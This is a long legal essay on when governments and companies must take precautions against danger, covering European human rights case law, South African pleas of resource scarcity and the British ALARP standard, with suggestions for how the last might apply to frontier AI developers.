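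When a disaster has both natural and human causes, the authorities' degree of control over the danger matters most. UK Human Rights Blog's *Flooding claims from Vladivostok get to Strasbourg* (2012) describes a day in August 2001 when a month's rain fell on the Russian city. A water company released water from a reservoir into a spillway, at a rate that rose from 12 to 167 cubic metres a second. The channel could not carry that much, and one woman had to wade through breast-deep water with her 21-month-old son. The heavy rain did not make this a purely natural disaster, because people had built the reservoir, controlled the releases and neglected the channel. In *Kolyadenko and Others v. Russia*, the Court classed running the reservoir as a dangerous industrial activity, and the residents won.

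### Would the missing measure have helped?

A government that failed to take an obvious precaution can still argue that the victim would have died anyway. In *Osman*, the British government wanted claimants to prove that the missing measure would have been likely to prevent the attack. The Court set a looser test, which referred to measures that "might have been expected" to avoid the risk. But the judges came closer to the government's version when they considered the facts, objecting that nobody could say a search or psychiatric detention "would in fact" have stopped the attacker, Paget-Lewis.

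The Court later adopted a test more generous to claimants. In *E. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2002), which concerned social workers' failure to protect four children from an abusive stepfather, it held that claimants had to show only that reasonable measures could have had a "real prospect" of changing the outcome or reducing the harm, not that the abuse would never have happened "but for" the authorities' failure. The Court has not attached a percentage to "real prospect". A precaution with, say, a one-in-three chance of saving someone could probably satisfy this test, although it would fail a test that required it to work more often than not.

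*Budayeva* shows how the answer can vary with the kind of harm. A Russian court had found that the dam was designed for a flow of 500 cubic metres a second, whereas the mudslide reached 2,000, so even a fully repaired dam might have failed. The European Court accepted that better defences might not have saved the town's buildings, and that there was no proof a warning system would have protected a block of flats. But people can escape if they are warned. The Court found a causal link between the authorities' failures and the death of Vladimir Budayev, who had stayed behind to help his wife's parents escape. It rejected the residents' claims for their property, partly because the causal link was less clear and partly because governments have more latitude in protecting possessions from the weather than in protecting lives.

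The real-prospect test also bears on the school shooting in *Kurt*, where a warning to the school didn't need to be certain to work. A telephone call would have taken almost no effort, and a teacher who knew about the ban would probably not have let the boy leave class with his father. But a father determined to kill his son might have waited outside the gates or chosen another day, so Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Kurt v Austria* is too confident in arguing that a better risk assessment and a warning to the school would have left "little doubt" that the murder could be avoided. The family's greater difficulty was at the earlier step, where the majority found no discernible risk to the boy's life.

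### Dangers that build up over decades

Osman's test works best for a danger that threatens particular people and could strike at any time. Climate change threatens everyone gradually, and no single precaution will stop it. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of older Swiss women complained that their government was doing too little about global warming, which exposes them to dangerous heatwaves. The Court decided the case under Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life, but drew on principles it had developed under Article 2.

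The court gave Switzerland little freedom over whether to commit to fighting climate change and set targets for doing so, because the threat was so grave and states had already agreed on the general aim. But it gave the government wide freedom to choose the means, such as a carbon tax, stricter building rules or subsidies for trains, as long as the measures formed a coherent plan that could meet the targets.

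The Court then checked whether Switzerland had such a plan, looking for a date for reaching carbon neutrality, interim targets, evidence of progress, regular updates and timely action. Switzerland had gaps in its legislation and had missed an earlier target for cutting emissions. It had also never put a number on how much greenhouse gas it could still emit while meeting its goal, either through a carbon budget or in some other way. The judges doubted that any framework could be effective without such a figure. Without it, nobody could tell whether the separate measures added up to enough. The Court ruled against Switzerland by sixteen votes to one.

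Switzerland also could not avoid responsibility by arguing that it produces only a small share of the world's emissions. The Court applied the real-prospect test here too, so the association did not have to prove that Swiss cuts alone would have prevented a heatwave. This approach lets judges review a long-term safety policy without designing it. They can require a government to state its goal, quantify what is needed to meet it and report on its progress, while leaving the choice of measures to officials and voters. The approach's weakness is that a government could produce a complete and carefully quantified plan that still did too little.

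### Is the test too vague, and too kind to governments?

Critics have good reason to call the Osman test vague. The Court has never clearly defined "immediate", so it is hard for officials to tell how close a danger must be before the duty begins. In the Istanbul tip case, it accepted as immediate a danger that had lasted for years. But in *Fernandes de Oliveira v. Portugal* (2019), where a psychiatric patient killed himself 26 days after a suicide attempt, the majority found no immediate risk because he had shown no worrying signs in the days before his death. Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque dissented, arguing that such a recent attempt was warning enough. He has also proposed replacing "immediate risk" with "present risk" in cases of domestic violence and of known, systemic failures.

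Vagueness tends to help governments, because the claimant usually has to prove the case and the authorities hold most of the records. The Osmans had to show what the police knew, although the police could not produce notes of several important meetings. The Court said the missing notes had not stopped a detective from reviewing the whole case in December 1987. That may be true, but the Court was relying on the detective's own report to show that nothing important was missing.

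Both complaints have good answers. A precise rule, such as a fixed number of days or a minimum probability of death, would have to work for stalkers, rubbish tips, mudslides and hospital wards, and officials rarely have a reliable probability for any of them. Some limit is also necessary because protecting one person often means restricting another. If the police could detain anyone who might conceivably become violent, many harmless people would lose their liberty. Stoyanova defends the "real and immediate" requirement for roughly this reason, although its limits are unclear. She adds that it does not apply to the general duty to maintain effective laws and safety systems, so a claimant can challenge a systemic failure without meeting it. It is then difficult to connect the general failure to a particular death.

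The Court has also made it harder for governments to benefit from controlling the evidence. In *Budayeva* it treated Russia's silence as a reason to rule against the state. It also criticised the Russian courts for expecting residents to prove how much of the damage was due to negligence, when there had been no official inquiry and only the authorities had the necessary information. A government that has considered a precaution and recorded a sensible reason for rejecting it is therefore in a far better position than one that cannot explain why it rejected or overlooked one.

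Claimants sometimes win even when the danger was not immediate. *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020), decided by the European Court of Human Rights, concerned a student who shot ten people dead at a Finnish college. The police had interviewed him the day before about videos he had posted online, but let him keep his licensed pistol. The Court agreed that the police did not have enough information to suspect a real and immediate risk to life. It still found a breach of Article 2, because any misuse of a gun is so dangerous that the authorities owed a special duty of diligence. Taking the pistol away while the police looked into the videos would have been a simple precaution.

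## When does a lack of resources excuse a government?

The European Court of Human Rights refuses to place an impossible or disproportionate burden on a government, but it has said little about how a government should prove that a burden is too heavy. South African judges have had to say more, because the country's 1996 Constitution gives everyone rights to housing, health care, food, water and social security that the state cannot yet fully provide. Hospitals, ministries, cities and a railway have told the Constitutional Court that they could not do more, and the Court believed some of them.

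Sections 26 and 27 of the Constitution require the state to adopt reasonable laws and policies aimed at the "progressive realisation" of each right, but only "within its available resources". The requirement to adopt reasonable laws and policies is a duty of conduct. The resource limit means that nobody can demand what the state cannot pay for. "Progressive realisation" allows the state to take years to reach the goal, provided it keeps making progress.

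The formula does not specify whose resources count. A hospital ward may have spent its budget while the health department still has money, and the department may have run out while the government could still raise taxes or cut other spending. Much of the later case law is about how far up this chain a court should look.

### Dialysis in Durban

Thiagraj Soobramoney, an unemployed man of 41 with diabetes, heart disease and irreversible kidney failure, needed regular dialysis to stay alive. He had spent his savings on private treatment, and the state hospital in Durban refused to take him. According to the hospital's evidence in *Soobramoney v Minister of Health (KwaZulu-Natal)* (Chaskalson, 1997), the hospital had 20 dialysis machines, some in poor condition. Ideally they would have served about 60 patients, but the hospital was treating 85, with one nurse for every 4.5 patients instead of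 the recommended 2.5. The provincial health department had overspent its budget by R152 million the year before and expected to overspend by R700 million that year.

The hospital rationed its dialysis machines under written guidelines. Patients whose kidneys could recover came first. Those with chronic kidney failure qualified only if they were fit for a transplant, and Soobramoney was not because he had heart disease. About 30% of patients with chronic kidney failure met the guidelines. Nobody argued that the guidelines were unreasonable or that the hospital had applied them unfairly.

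Soobramoney relied mainly on a separate clause, which forbids refusing anyone emergency medical treatment and does not mention resources. The Court held that a chronic illness is not an emergency under that clause. He also argued that the clinic could stay open longer, since some of its nurses were already working extra shifts at other hospitals. There is some support for this, because each session occupied a machine for six hours, including cleaning, and 85 patients with three sessions a week would have used less than half of the machines' total hours. Money for nurses was probably the tighter limit. The Court replied that longer hours would mean overtime pay and more wear on ageing machines, and that the hospital would have to offer the same treatment to everyone in his position, at about R60,000 per patient per year. The Court ruled against him, and he died soon afterwards.

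Chaskalson wrote that a court would be "slow to interfere with rational decisions taken in good faith" by political bodies and medical authorities. The hospital deserved to win on its own evidence, because admitting Soobramoney would have put other patients at risk. But the Court should have examined the province's case more closely. When Soobramoney's lawyers argued that the state could give the clinic more money, the Court pointed to the strain on the health budget without examining how the province had set that budget. Scott and Alston, in *Adjudicating Constitutional Priorities in a Transnational Context*, argued that the judgment would be problematic if courts repeated it in later cases. One reason to agree is that "rational" and "in good faith" is a weaker test than the Constitution's requirement of "reasonable" measures, since an official can act honestly and logically on a budget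 that is far too small.

### A housing programme with a gap

The Court used the stronger word three years later. About 900 people, 510 of them children, had left a settlement near Cape Town that had no water, sanitation or refuse collection. Several had waited years for low-cost housing. They moved onto private land earmarked for such housing, and the municipality evicted them in midwinter, bulldozing and burning their homes. Samtani's *The International Impact of 'Government of the Republic of South Africa'* describes how they then moved to a sports field, where rain destroyed the shelters they had put up. The case is named after Irene Grootboom, one of the residents.

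In *Government of the Republic of South Africa v Grootboom and Others*, Yacoob (2000) faulted the government's large national housing programme because it built permanent houses for people who could wait and had nothing for people with no roof at all. He did not find the programme too small. The Court would not ask "whether public money could have been better spent". It left the amount to the government but expected a reasonable part of the housing budget to go to those in desperate need.

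Soobramoney's need was at least as desperate, so the two results are hard to reconcile. The best explanation is that giving him dialysis could have taken a machine from someone who might recover, whereas basic shelter for families on a sports field would have delayed some permanent houses. The hospital had also excluded him under a rule designed to help as many patients as possible, while the housing authorities had no comparable reason for leaving out the people in the greatest need.

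After the residents won, most municipalities added a "Grootboom allocation" to their budgets, but ESCR-Net's *Government of the Republic of South Africa. & Ors v Grootboom* calls the results for the community itself disappointing. Irene Grootboom was still living in a shack when she died in 2008.

### Checking the government's figures

In 2002 the Court considered a case about a drug that cost almost nothing. Nevirapine, given once to a mother in labour and once to her baby, greatly reduces the chance that she will pass on HIV. The manufacturer had offered it to the South African government free for five years, but the government confined it to two pilot sites in each province, and doctors at other public hospitals could not prescribe it. The Treatment Action Campaign, an AIDS activist group, sued.

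The government argued that a proper programme also needed testing, counselling and formula milk, which were expensive, and it raised doubts about the drug's safety and about resistance. The Court ordered the government to lift the restriction without delay, but did not order the full programme everywhere at once. Many hospitals outside the pilot sites could already test and counsel mothers, and the cost of building up services elsewhere did not justify withholding a free drug at those hospitals.

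In *Khosa*, decided in March 2004, destitute Mozambicans who had lived in South Africa for years as permanent residents challenged legislation that reserved social grants for citizens. The government estimated that including permanent residents would cost between R243 million and R672 million a year. The majority took the wide range as a sign of guesswork. It then compared the estimates with the R26.2 billion that the state already spent on grants. Even the highest estimate, which sounds unaffordable on its own, was less than 3% of that total, and the residents won.

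The Court went further in *Blue Moonlight* (2011). A property company wanted to evict 86 poor people from a disused industrial building in Johannesburg. The city gave emergency housing to people it had removed from dangerous buildings, but not to people evicted by private owners. It said it had no budget for the second group and that the province should pay. The judges held that the city could not rely on its failure to budget for something it should have planned for. They also observed that it had described its housing budget without giving a clear account of its overall finances. The city had to find the occupiers temporary accommodation before the owner could evict them.

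The Court's approach to a lack of funds had changed a good deal since *Soobramoney*. If no money had been budgeted for something, that showed only that the government had decided not to fund it, and the judges asked whether that decision was reasonable.

### Safety on Cape Town's trains

The railway case, unlike the earlier ones, was about protecting people from violence. On 8 June 2001 Juan van Minnen died on a commuter train in Cape Town. His father, several people who said they had been attacked on trains, the widows of two men killed on trains, and a new association called the Rail Commuters Action Group sued Metrorail, which ran the trains, the corporation that owned the commuter rail assets, and the ministers responsible for transport and the police. Most defendants in the earlier cases were ordinary public authorities, but Metrorail was a division of Transnet, a company wholly owned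 by the state but entitled to pursue a profit, which makes it the closest of these defendants to a private firm.

The government had dissolved the specialised railway police in 1986. When the case began, 35 police officers were covering 690 km of line, according to Daily Maverick's *Pontius Pilate Prasa* (2018), an opinion piece by one of the commuters' lawyers. Most passengers had no other way to travel. Mail & Guardian's *Safe, my china!* (2004) reports that commuters' average monthly income in 2000 ranged from R1,868 to R3,265, depending on the province.

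The commuters won in the High Court, which ordered the rail bodies and the transport minister to put adequate security in place and report back within four months. The court thought this required at least some control over who entered stations, fewer trains running with open doors, and repairs to broken windows.

The commuters then lost completely in the Supreme Court of Appeal. Howie and Cloete (2003), in *Transnet Ltd t/a Metrorail and Others v Rail Commuters Action Group*, held that the law required the rail bodies to provide transport and left crime to the police. They also found the evidence inadequate, because the commuters had relied on written statements that the rail bodies' experts disputed. The experts denied, for example, that controlling access to stations would reduce crime. A South African court that decides such a case on paper normally has to accept the defendant's version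 of disputed facts, and on that version there was nothing better the rail bodies could effectively do. A duty-holder could therefore defeat a claim about its safety measures just by producing experts who disagreed, unless the claimants asked for a trial.

A third judge, Streicher, reached the same result by considering the railway's funding. The transport department subsidised commuter trains by about R93 million a month, and no court could order it to pay more. He reasoned that the standard of service must depend on the subsidy, so the law could require only a service that left the public better off than having no trains. The commuters had at first demanded at least three guards and a conductor on every train, but dropped the demand when Metrorail said it would have to stop running the service. Streicher had a point about such demands, since closing the railway would have hurt the people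 the case was meant to help. But almost any train that poor people still chose to board would pass his test, however dangerous it was.

The police argued more carefully that their resources were limited. They said they had many priorities, officers posted to trains would have to come from somewhere else, and the Western Cape was among the regions with the lowest crime rates. They had chosen to send resources to neglected areas and priority crimes. The commuters did not challenge most of this, and the police won in both appeal courts.

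In *Rail Commuters Action Group and Others v Transnet Ltd t/a Metrorail* (2004), a unanimous Constitutional Court overturned the ruling on the rail bodies. O'Regan, writing for the court, held that they had to ensure that reasonable security measures were in place, whoever carried them out. Passengers were especially vulnerable because they could not get off a moving train to escape an attacker.

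O'Regan then explained how to judge whether measures are reasonable. A court should consider the nature of the duty, its social and economic setting, and how close it is to the duty-holder's core activities. The closer the duty is to those activities, and the graver the danger, the more the duty-holder must do. A railway, for example, must do more to protect people from threats to life than from pickpockets. Resources are also relevant, but a public body cannot succeed "simply on the basis of a bald assertion of resource constraints". It must detail exactly what money or people it lacks and set the shortage "in the context of the overall resourcing of the organ of state".

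The last requirement stops a duty-holder from relying on a limit it set itself. Suppose a railway allots R10 million to security and spends all of it. Its security manager can truthfully say there is no money left for guards. But if the railway spent R50 million refurbishing its offices that same year, the manager's statement does not show that the railway could not afford guards.

The rule also leaves managers discretion, because the Court would ask only whether a reasonable decision-maker could have acted as they did. O'Regan linked the demand for detail to accountability, because officials must disclose their reasons, and the Court's restraint to effectiveness, because officials still choose the measures.

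The rail bodies' main defence was that passengers' safety was the police's job, although the judgment is often remembered as one in which a company argued that it couldn't afford to do more and lost. O'Regan stated the rule on resources in general terms. The Court declared that the duty existed but prescribed no particular measures, so it never examined the railway's accounts in detail. Fourteen years later, the commuters' lawyer was still accusing the railway's managers of disclaiming responsibility, though he is not a neutral witness.

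### Guards and open doors

A 2015 South African case tested whether a limited budget can excuse a public body. On New Year's Day 2011, three unarmed men robbed and beat Irvine Mashongwa on a moving train in Pretoria, then threw him out. Surgeons amputated his left leg. He sued the Passenger Rail Agency of South Africa (PRASA), which by then ran Metrorail, for posting no guards on the train and for letting it run with its doors open.

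On the first ground, PRASA cited its limited budget. It spent about R80 million a year on security in the region and employed 600 guards there, none of whom rode on trains. It said that putting guards on the trains could easily cost more than R200 million. Mogoeng (2015), in *Mashongwa v PRASA*, called the figures speculation without a proper security plan behind them, and said that PRASA's financial information "arguably amounts to bald assertions". PRASA had not explained whether it had considered cheaper measures such as alarms or panic buttons. It relied on random searches that required the passenger's consent, so a robber with a knife could refuse to be searched.

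Yet the claim about guards failed. The region had at most five reported violent incidents a month, the attackers had no weapons for a guard to take away, and the Court said it lacked the information to decide whether PRASA's choices were reasonable. It therefore could not find negligence. This is hard to reconcile with *Rail Commuters*. If a public body must supply the details, its failure to supply them should count against it, as Russia's silence about its mudslide defences did at the European Court of Human Rights. The burden of proof may explain the difference, because it fell on Mashongwa, who was suing for damages. But PRASA still benefited from either keeping poor records or not producing good ones.

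Mashongwa won because PRASA had left the train's doors open. Its own operating rules required staff to close them whenever a train was moving, and doing so cost nothing extra. The Court thought the robbers would probably not have managed to throw him out before the next station if the doors had been shut. A shortage of money can excuse a railway for not hiring guards, but not for skipping a free precaution that its own rules already required.

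The rights to life and to freedom from violence do not contain the words "within its available resources", but Mogoeng saw no reason in principle why the resource test used for housing and health care should not apply to them too. He held that PRASA should be compared with a reasonable public body, not a reasonable individual.

### The UN covenant's "maximum"

South Africa's drafters borrowed much of their formula from the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 UN treaty. The covenant seems stricter because it requires each state to take steps "to the maximum of its available resources", which suggests that a government must do more than stay within a sensible range. The committee of experts that monitors the treaty also counts help from other countries among a state's available resources.

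In a general comment of 1990, the committee set its strictest rule for people's most basic needs, such as essential food, primary health care and simple shelter. If a government fails to meet these needs and blames a lack of resources, it must prove that it has made every effort to use everything at its disposal and has put these needs first. A balanced budget is not sufficient proof. In 2007 the committee listed what it would consider when a government says it lacks resources, including the country's level of development, the seriousness of the failure, other urgent demands such as a natural disaster, and whether the government looked for low-cost options or asked for international help.

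The gap between the two standards has since narrowed. In 2008 the UN adopted a procedure that lets individuals complain to the committee. During the negotiations, some states wanted the committee to grant governments a margin of appreciation. Others feared that it would then accept violations too readily. According to Samtani, the South African scholar Lillian Chenwi helped break the deadlock by pointing delegates to *Grootboom*. The committee now has to consider whether a state's steps were reasonable, bearing in mind that a range of policies may comply.

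### Germany's "proviso of the possible"

German judges faced a similar problem under a constitution that contains almost no express rights to public services. In the 1970s, applicants rejected by overcrowded universities argued that the right to choose an occupation entitled them to a place. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted that such a right might exist, but subjected it to the "proviso of the possible", meaning what an individual "may reasonably claim from society". Universities had to use their full capacity and give applicants a fair chance at the existing places, but applicants could not demand that the state create more places.

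The proviso's name is misleading, as Munaretto explains in *Fundamental Rights and Limited Possibilities*. The proviso covers not only true impossibility but also things a state could do at the expense of other rights and public needs. In those cases the legislature decides what will be possible. The court confirmed this when it reviewed the Covid school closures. It recognised a right to school education but left the legislature to weigh the cost of teaching against its other important duties.

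Dieter Grimm, a former judge of the court, suggested that judges applying the proviso should ask whether the state can reasonably be expected to provide protection, given everyone else's rights. Munaretto finds that the court avoids weighing these interests in full. He sees the same restraint in the European Court of Human Rights, which accepted the proviso in a case about cuts to a Portuguese woman's pension. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that the idea merely helps to preserve the existing order. That criticism has force where a legislature has never seriously considered spending more, because judges who apply the proviso then treat an old budget as fixed.

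The duty to use existing capacity is the proviso's most useful part for judging a claim that resources are scarce, because a court can use it to find waste without deciding how large the budget should be. In Durban, the court would have examined the hours when the dialysis machines stood idle, and the hospital would have had to show that it could not use them then because of nurses' pay or wear on the machines.

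### Is there a minimum that scarcity cannot excuse?

The UN committee calls the most basic level of each right its "minimum core". In the strong version, a state must meet this level whatever its budget. The committee's 1990 version is slightly weaker, since a state can still excuse a failure by proving that it made every effort.

Supporters of a minimum core urged the Constitutional Court to adopt one in *Grootboom*. They mainly argue that reasonableness review gives a homeless family a right to a sensible housing policy but not to shelter. The family must challenge a national programme, which takes lawyers and experts, and may win a better programme that reaches it only years later. A minimum core would establish what the government must pay for first, and would let a person without food or shelter make a simple claim that the government must answer. It would also protect people with little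 political influence, whom a legislature can easily leave until last.

The Court declined to define the floor because needs differ too much for one definition: some people need land, others a house and others a loan. The judges also said they had too little information, whereas the UN committee had years of reports from many countries. In the nevirapine case they added that the state could not give everyone even a core service immediately, and that courts are badly placed to make decisions with such wide social and economic effects. A court can still consider people's most urgent needs when deciding whether a policy is reasonable. In *Mazibuko* (2009), the Court again declined to define a minimum when it refused to fix how much free water a household should receive.

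The German cases weaken the argument about information. The Federal Constitutional Court exempts certain minimum rights from the proviso, including the right to enough money to subsist. In its 2010 ruling on unemployment benefits, the court required the legislature to set up a consistent way of calculating the amount, but did not choose the amount itself. A court can enforce a minimum in this way without knowing in advance what it should be.

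It does not answer the argument from poverty. Germany can pay a subsistence income to everyone who needs it, but South Africa in 2000 could not have housed everyone at once. Declaring an immediate right that the state could not honour would have encouraged officials to ignore it. The committee's intermediate position seems the most defensible for a poor country. The government may fall short of the floor, but it must then prove that it gave the floor priority. *Grootboom* comes close to this, since it treats a programme that leaves out the most desperate as unreasonable, however well it serves others. The two approaches differ mostly in who must produce the evidence, and *Mashongwa* shows how much that can matter.

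### What courts ask about a plea of scarcity

No court uses a fixed checklist, but judges and the UN committee have put these questions to governments that said they could not do more:

1. What exactly is short (money, trained staff, equipment or time), and by how much?
2. Is scarcity the real reason, or does the duty-holder also reject precautions that cost almost nothing?
3. How large is the cost beside the duty-holder's whole budget, and how reliable is the estimate?
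4. Who set the budget, and should they have foreseen this need?
5. Is the duty-holder making full use of the people and equipment it already has?
6. Which cheaper or partial measures did it consider, and why did it reject them?
7. How grave is the danger, and how close is it to the duty-holder's main business?
8. Who goes without protection, under what rule, and does the rule leave out those in the greatest need?
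9. What would it cost to do the same for everyone in the claimant's position, and who would lose as a result?
10. Did the duty-holder ask anyone else for money or help?
11. Is protection improving over time, and does the duty-holder have a plan for the rest?

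## What does "as low as reasonably practicable" demand?

Under the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") standard, the cost of a precaution matters only in comparison with the risk it would remove. A British employer therefore generally cannot defend itself by saying it lacked the money, whereas a South African railway can if it proves the shortage in detail. British regulators have spent decades working out how to compare cost with risk, and some researchers now want frontier AI developers to use the same method.

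### A death in a coal mine

The usual reading of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal decision. Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground road when part of its side fell and killed him. A fossilised tree had left a slippery, hidden weakness in the wall. The Coal Board had not supported that stretch with timber or lining, although more than half of the roads had artificial support, according to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary by the advice organisation CASCAIDr.

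The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the failure had not been reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". The owner had to make a "computation", weighing the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner would win only if there was a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

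The Coal Board lost because its officials had never considered whether they could reasonably support the road. Elliott and Appleby, a barrister and a solicitor, point out that Asquith had too little evidence about the risk or the cost to carry out his own computation. The formula that British regulators still quote therefore did not decide the case.

### The employer has to justify stopping

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 puts a similar burden on an employer once prosecutors have shown that it exposed people to a risk. According to *ALARP "at a glance"*, by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main workplace safety regulator, inspectors presume that an employer should adopt a precaution unless it can show that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees obviously would be grossly disproportionate, but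 spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously would not.

If the same rule applied to a frontier developer, it would have to explain why another month of testing was not worth the cost. A critic would not have to prove that the extra month would have found a fault.

The European Commission thought even this standard was too lenient. It argued that EU law made employers responsible for their workers' safety, with no general exception for what was reasonably practicable, but the EU's Court of Justice dismissed its case against the United Kingdom in 2007. *The economic impact of ONR safety regulation* (Radov, Spackman and Koenig, 2016), a review that Britain's nuclear regulator commissioned from outside economists, says the ruling relied on gross disproportion. British officials therefore had a reason to keep that phrase.

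### Good practice comes first

Inspectors rarely need to make Asquith's computation. They first compare an employer's precautions with good practice, which HSE defines as the standards it has "judged and recognised as satisfying the law" for a particular kind of risk. HSE settles these standards in discussion with employers, trade unions, suppliers and others. An employer that wants to use a different method must show that it controls the risk at least as well.

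*Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's October 2025 guide for its inspectors, ranks sources of good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court. Officially approved codes come first, followed by regulators' guidance, then standards from bodies such as industry associations, and finally unwritten industry habits. Only approved codes have a special legal status. Good practice in general is a regulator's policy, and a court can disagree with it.

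Good practice also differs from best practice. If a few employers adopt an unusually strict precaution, HSE tells its inspectors not to enforce it against everyone else until HSE has evaluated it and recognised it as good practice. One AI developer's decision to hold every model back for six months would not bind its rivals. Developers also could not make a weak precaution sufficient just by all adopting it, because the regulator decides what counts as good practice.

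The standard changes with knowledge and technology. Employers must review their precautions as new methods appear, but HSE accepts that rebuilding an old plant to modern standards may cost too much. The owner must then look for a partial upgrade or another way to reduce the risk. Similarly, an AI developer might not have to retrain an old model still in use, but might have to add a monitor to it.

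If a new technology has no good practice of its own, HSE expects the employer to follow existing good practice where it applies and work out the rest from first principles. ONR reduces this to asking what more the employer could do and why it shouldn't do it. The employer should start with the safest option and, if it can't reasonably adopt that in full, consider partial measures and combinations. It may also need to put a quick, simple fix in place while it builds a better one.

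Both regulators prefer some kinds of precaution to others. ONR prefers employers to remove a hazard rather than reduce it, and to reduce it rather than merely control it. Among controls, it prefers robust engineering to rules that people must remember to follow. For an AI developer, this ranking would put excluding pathogen-making instructions from the training data above training the model not to repeat them. Asking customers in the terms of use not to request them would come last.

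Employers have less choice under ALARP than governments have in human rights courts. A government can usually satisfy the European Court of Human Rights by choosing one of several reasonable measures. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of chemical plants and other major hazards, says an employer must adopt every option, or combination of options, that is reasonably practicable. The employer can't choose a much cheaper option that protects people less.

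Frontier developers would have to work mostly from first principles. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that other industries can derive detailed safety requirements from established regulations and standards, which frontier AI lacks. There are exceptions, such as restricting access to a computer network, which companies have long known how to do. But the rest would depend on explicitly comparing costs and benefits, the part of ALARP that regulators have practised least. Radov and colleagues found that such comparisons were very rare at ONR because good practice settled most questions. In their interviews, they found only one case where anyone had put a number on gross disproportion.

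### Which costs count?

ONR holds every company to the same standard, whatever its size and whether or not it can afford the precautions. The Court of Appeal gave the reason in *R v Howe*, a 1999 sentencing case. If the care a company owed depended on its finances, the court said, employees of a small firm could be at greater risk than employees of a large one. A start-up with $20 million and a developer with $20 billion would therefore have to take the same precautions against the same danger. If the start-up couldn't pay for them, it would have to find an equally effective method that cost less, or give up the activity.

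A shortage can still affect the timing of safety measures. ONR accepts that priorities and the availability of the means to carry out a measure can sometimes count as part of the "time" or "trouble" involved. A company with one qualified team might reasonably fix the worst fault in March and the next in June, but it would still have to fix both.

Elliott and Appleby argue that *Howe* cannot apply to public bodies, because Parliament sets their budgets and safety law should not force them to spend more than Parliament has allowed. This resembles the Cape Town argument based on the railway's subsidy. Frontier developers have a much weaker claim to such an exception, since they and their investors decide how much money to raise and what to spend it on.

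Under ALARP, a company can count what a precaution costs it, including lost profit. If a power station has to shut down while engineers install a safety device, its owner can count the lost sales. ONR warns against inflating these figures. If the owner had already planned a three-week shutdown and the device requires a fourth week, the owner can count only the sales lost in the fourth. HSE also expects employers to subtract any savings, such as lower repair bills.

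The same method would let a developer count the profit it lost by delaying a model, which partly undoes the rule against considering wealth. If the same tests delayed two companies' models by a month, a company that expected to earn $1 billion from its model that month could claim a far greater sacrifice than one that expected $10 million.

When ONR judges what is reasonably practicable, it excludes risks and sacrifices outside the company's own undertaking, and it says it has no authority to weigh national aims such as "keeping the lights on". By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not justify skipping a safeguard by saying that a delay would postpone medical discoveries or let a less careful rival take the lead. ONR can consider some risks beyond the company when it decides what action to take, but this does not reduce what the company must do.

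### The upper limit

A company could adopt every reasonably practicable precaution and still leave people in great danger. British regulators therefore also sort risks into three bands. They call a risk unacceptable if it is too high for society to live with, and broadly acceptable if it resembles the ordinary risks of daily life, such as crossing the road. They call the risks in between tolerable.

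*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that in the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

These limits are separate from the legal duty. A company must take reasonably practicable precautions even against a small risk, although ONR will rarely pursue a company that doesn't. If a risk is unacceptable, ONR expects urgent action even from a company that has met its ALARP duty, and the company cannot use a cost-benefit calculation to justify carrying on. If an ageing plant poses an intolerable risk, ONR expects the operator to stop running it unless there is no safer alternative.

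The upper limit matters for any technology whose makers do not know how to make it safe, because ALARP only compares the cost of the next precaution with its benefit. If the remaining precautions were all very expensive and would barely reduce the risk, ALARP alone would allow the activity to continue, however dangerous it was.

### How large is a gross disproportion?

No court has said how far the cost of a safety measure must exceed its benefit before the disproportion is gross, and HSE has no formula for deciding. Its rules of thumb come from evidence it gave in the 1980s to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. For risks to workers, it suggested that a company should accept costs up to three times the value of the safety benefit. For risks to the public, the factor was two if the risk was low and ten if it was high. HSE's guidance on major hazards uses a factor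 of at least ten where a risk is close to unacceptable.

To apply a factor, an analyst needs to put a price on preventing a death. Officials derive this price partly from what people are willing to pay for small reductions in their own risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay £20 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay £2 million to prevent, on average, one death. The price does not represent what any particular person's life is worth.

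Suppose a chemical plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 100 people, which is an average of 0.1 deaths a year. A new valve would halve the chance for 20 years, preventing an average of 0.05 deaths a year, or one death over the period. If the valve costs £6 million and preventing a death is worth £2 million, the cost is three times the benefit. With a factor of two, the company has to spend up to two times the benefit, or £4 million, so it can refuse the valve. With a factor of ten, it has to spend up to £20 million, so it must install the valve. An inspector would probably choose a factor close to ten, because a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 100 people is a large risk.

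The calculation is slightly too simple, because British officials give less weight to later benefits. HSE's guidance discounts safety benefits at an effective rate of 1.5% a year. At that rate, the valve prevents the equivalent of about 0.86 deaths today, which raises the ratio of cost to benefit from 3 to about 3.5 but changes neither result.

### The case against "gross"

Critics object that the law should not require spending that exceeds its benefit. Radov and colleagues argue that spending even twice what the benefit is worth to reduce a small, well-understood risk would look like bad practice in other public services, because the money might save more lives elsewhere, such as in a hospital. They accept that regulators should add a margin for harms that are hard to price, such as the effect of a nuclear accident on a country's energy policy. But they would call the result "proportionate",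 and expect it to lead to much the same decisions in most cases. Comparing costs and benefits in this way would bring ALARP closer to the Hand formula in American negligence law, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it prevents.

The higher courts have not consistently supported the word "gross" either. When the House of Lords considered "reasonably practicable" in *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), none of the judges used the phrase "gross disproportion", though two referred to Asquith's judgment.

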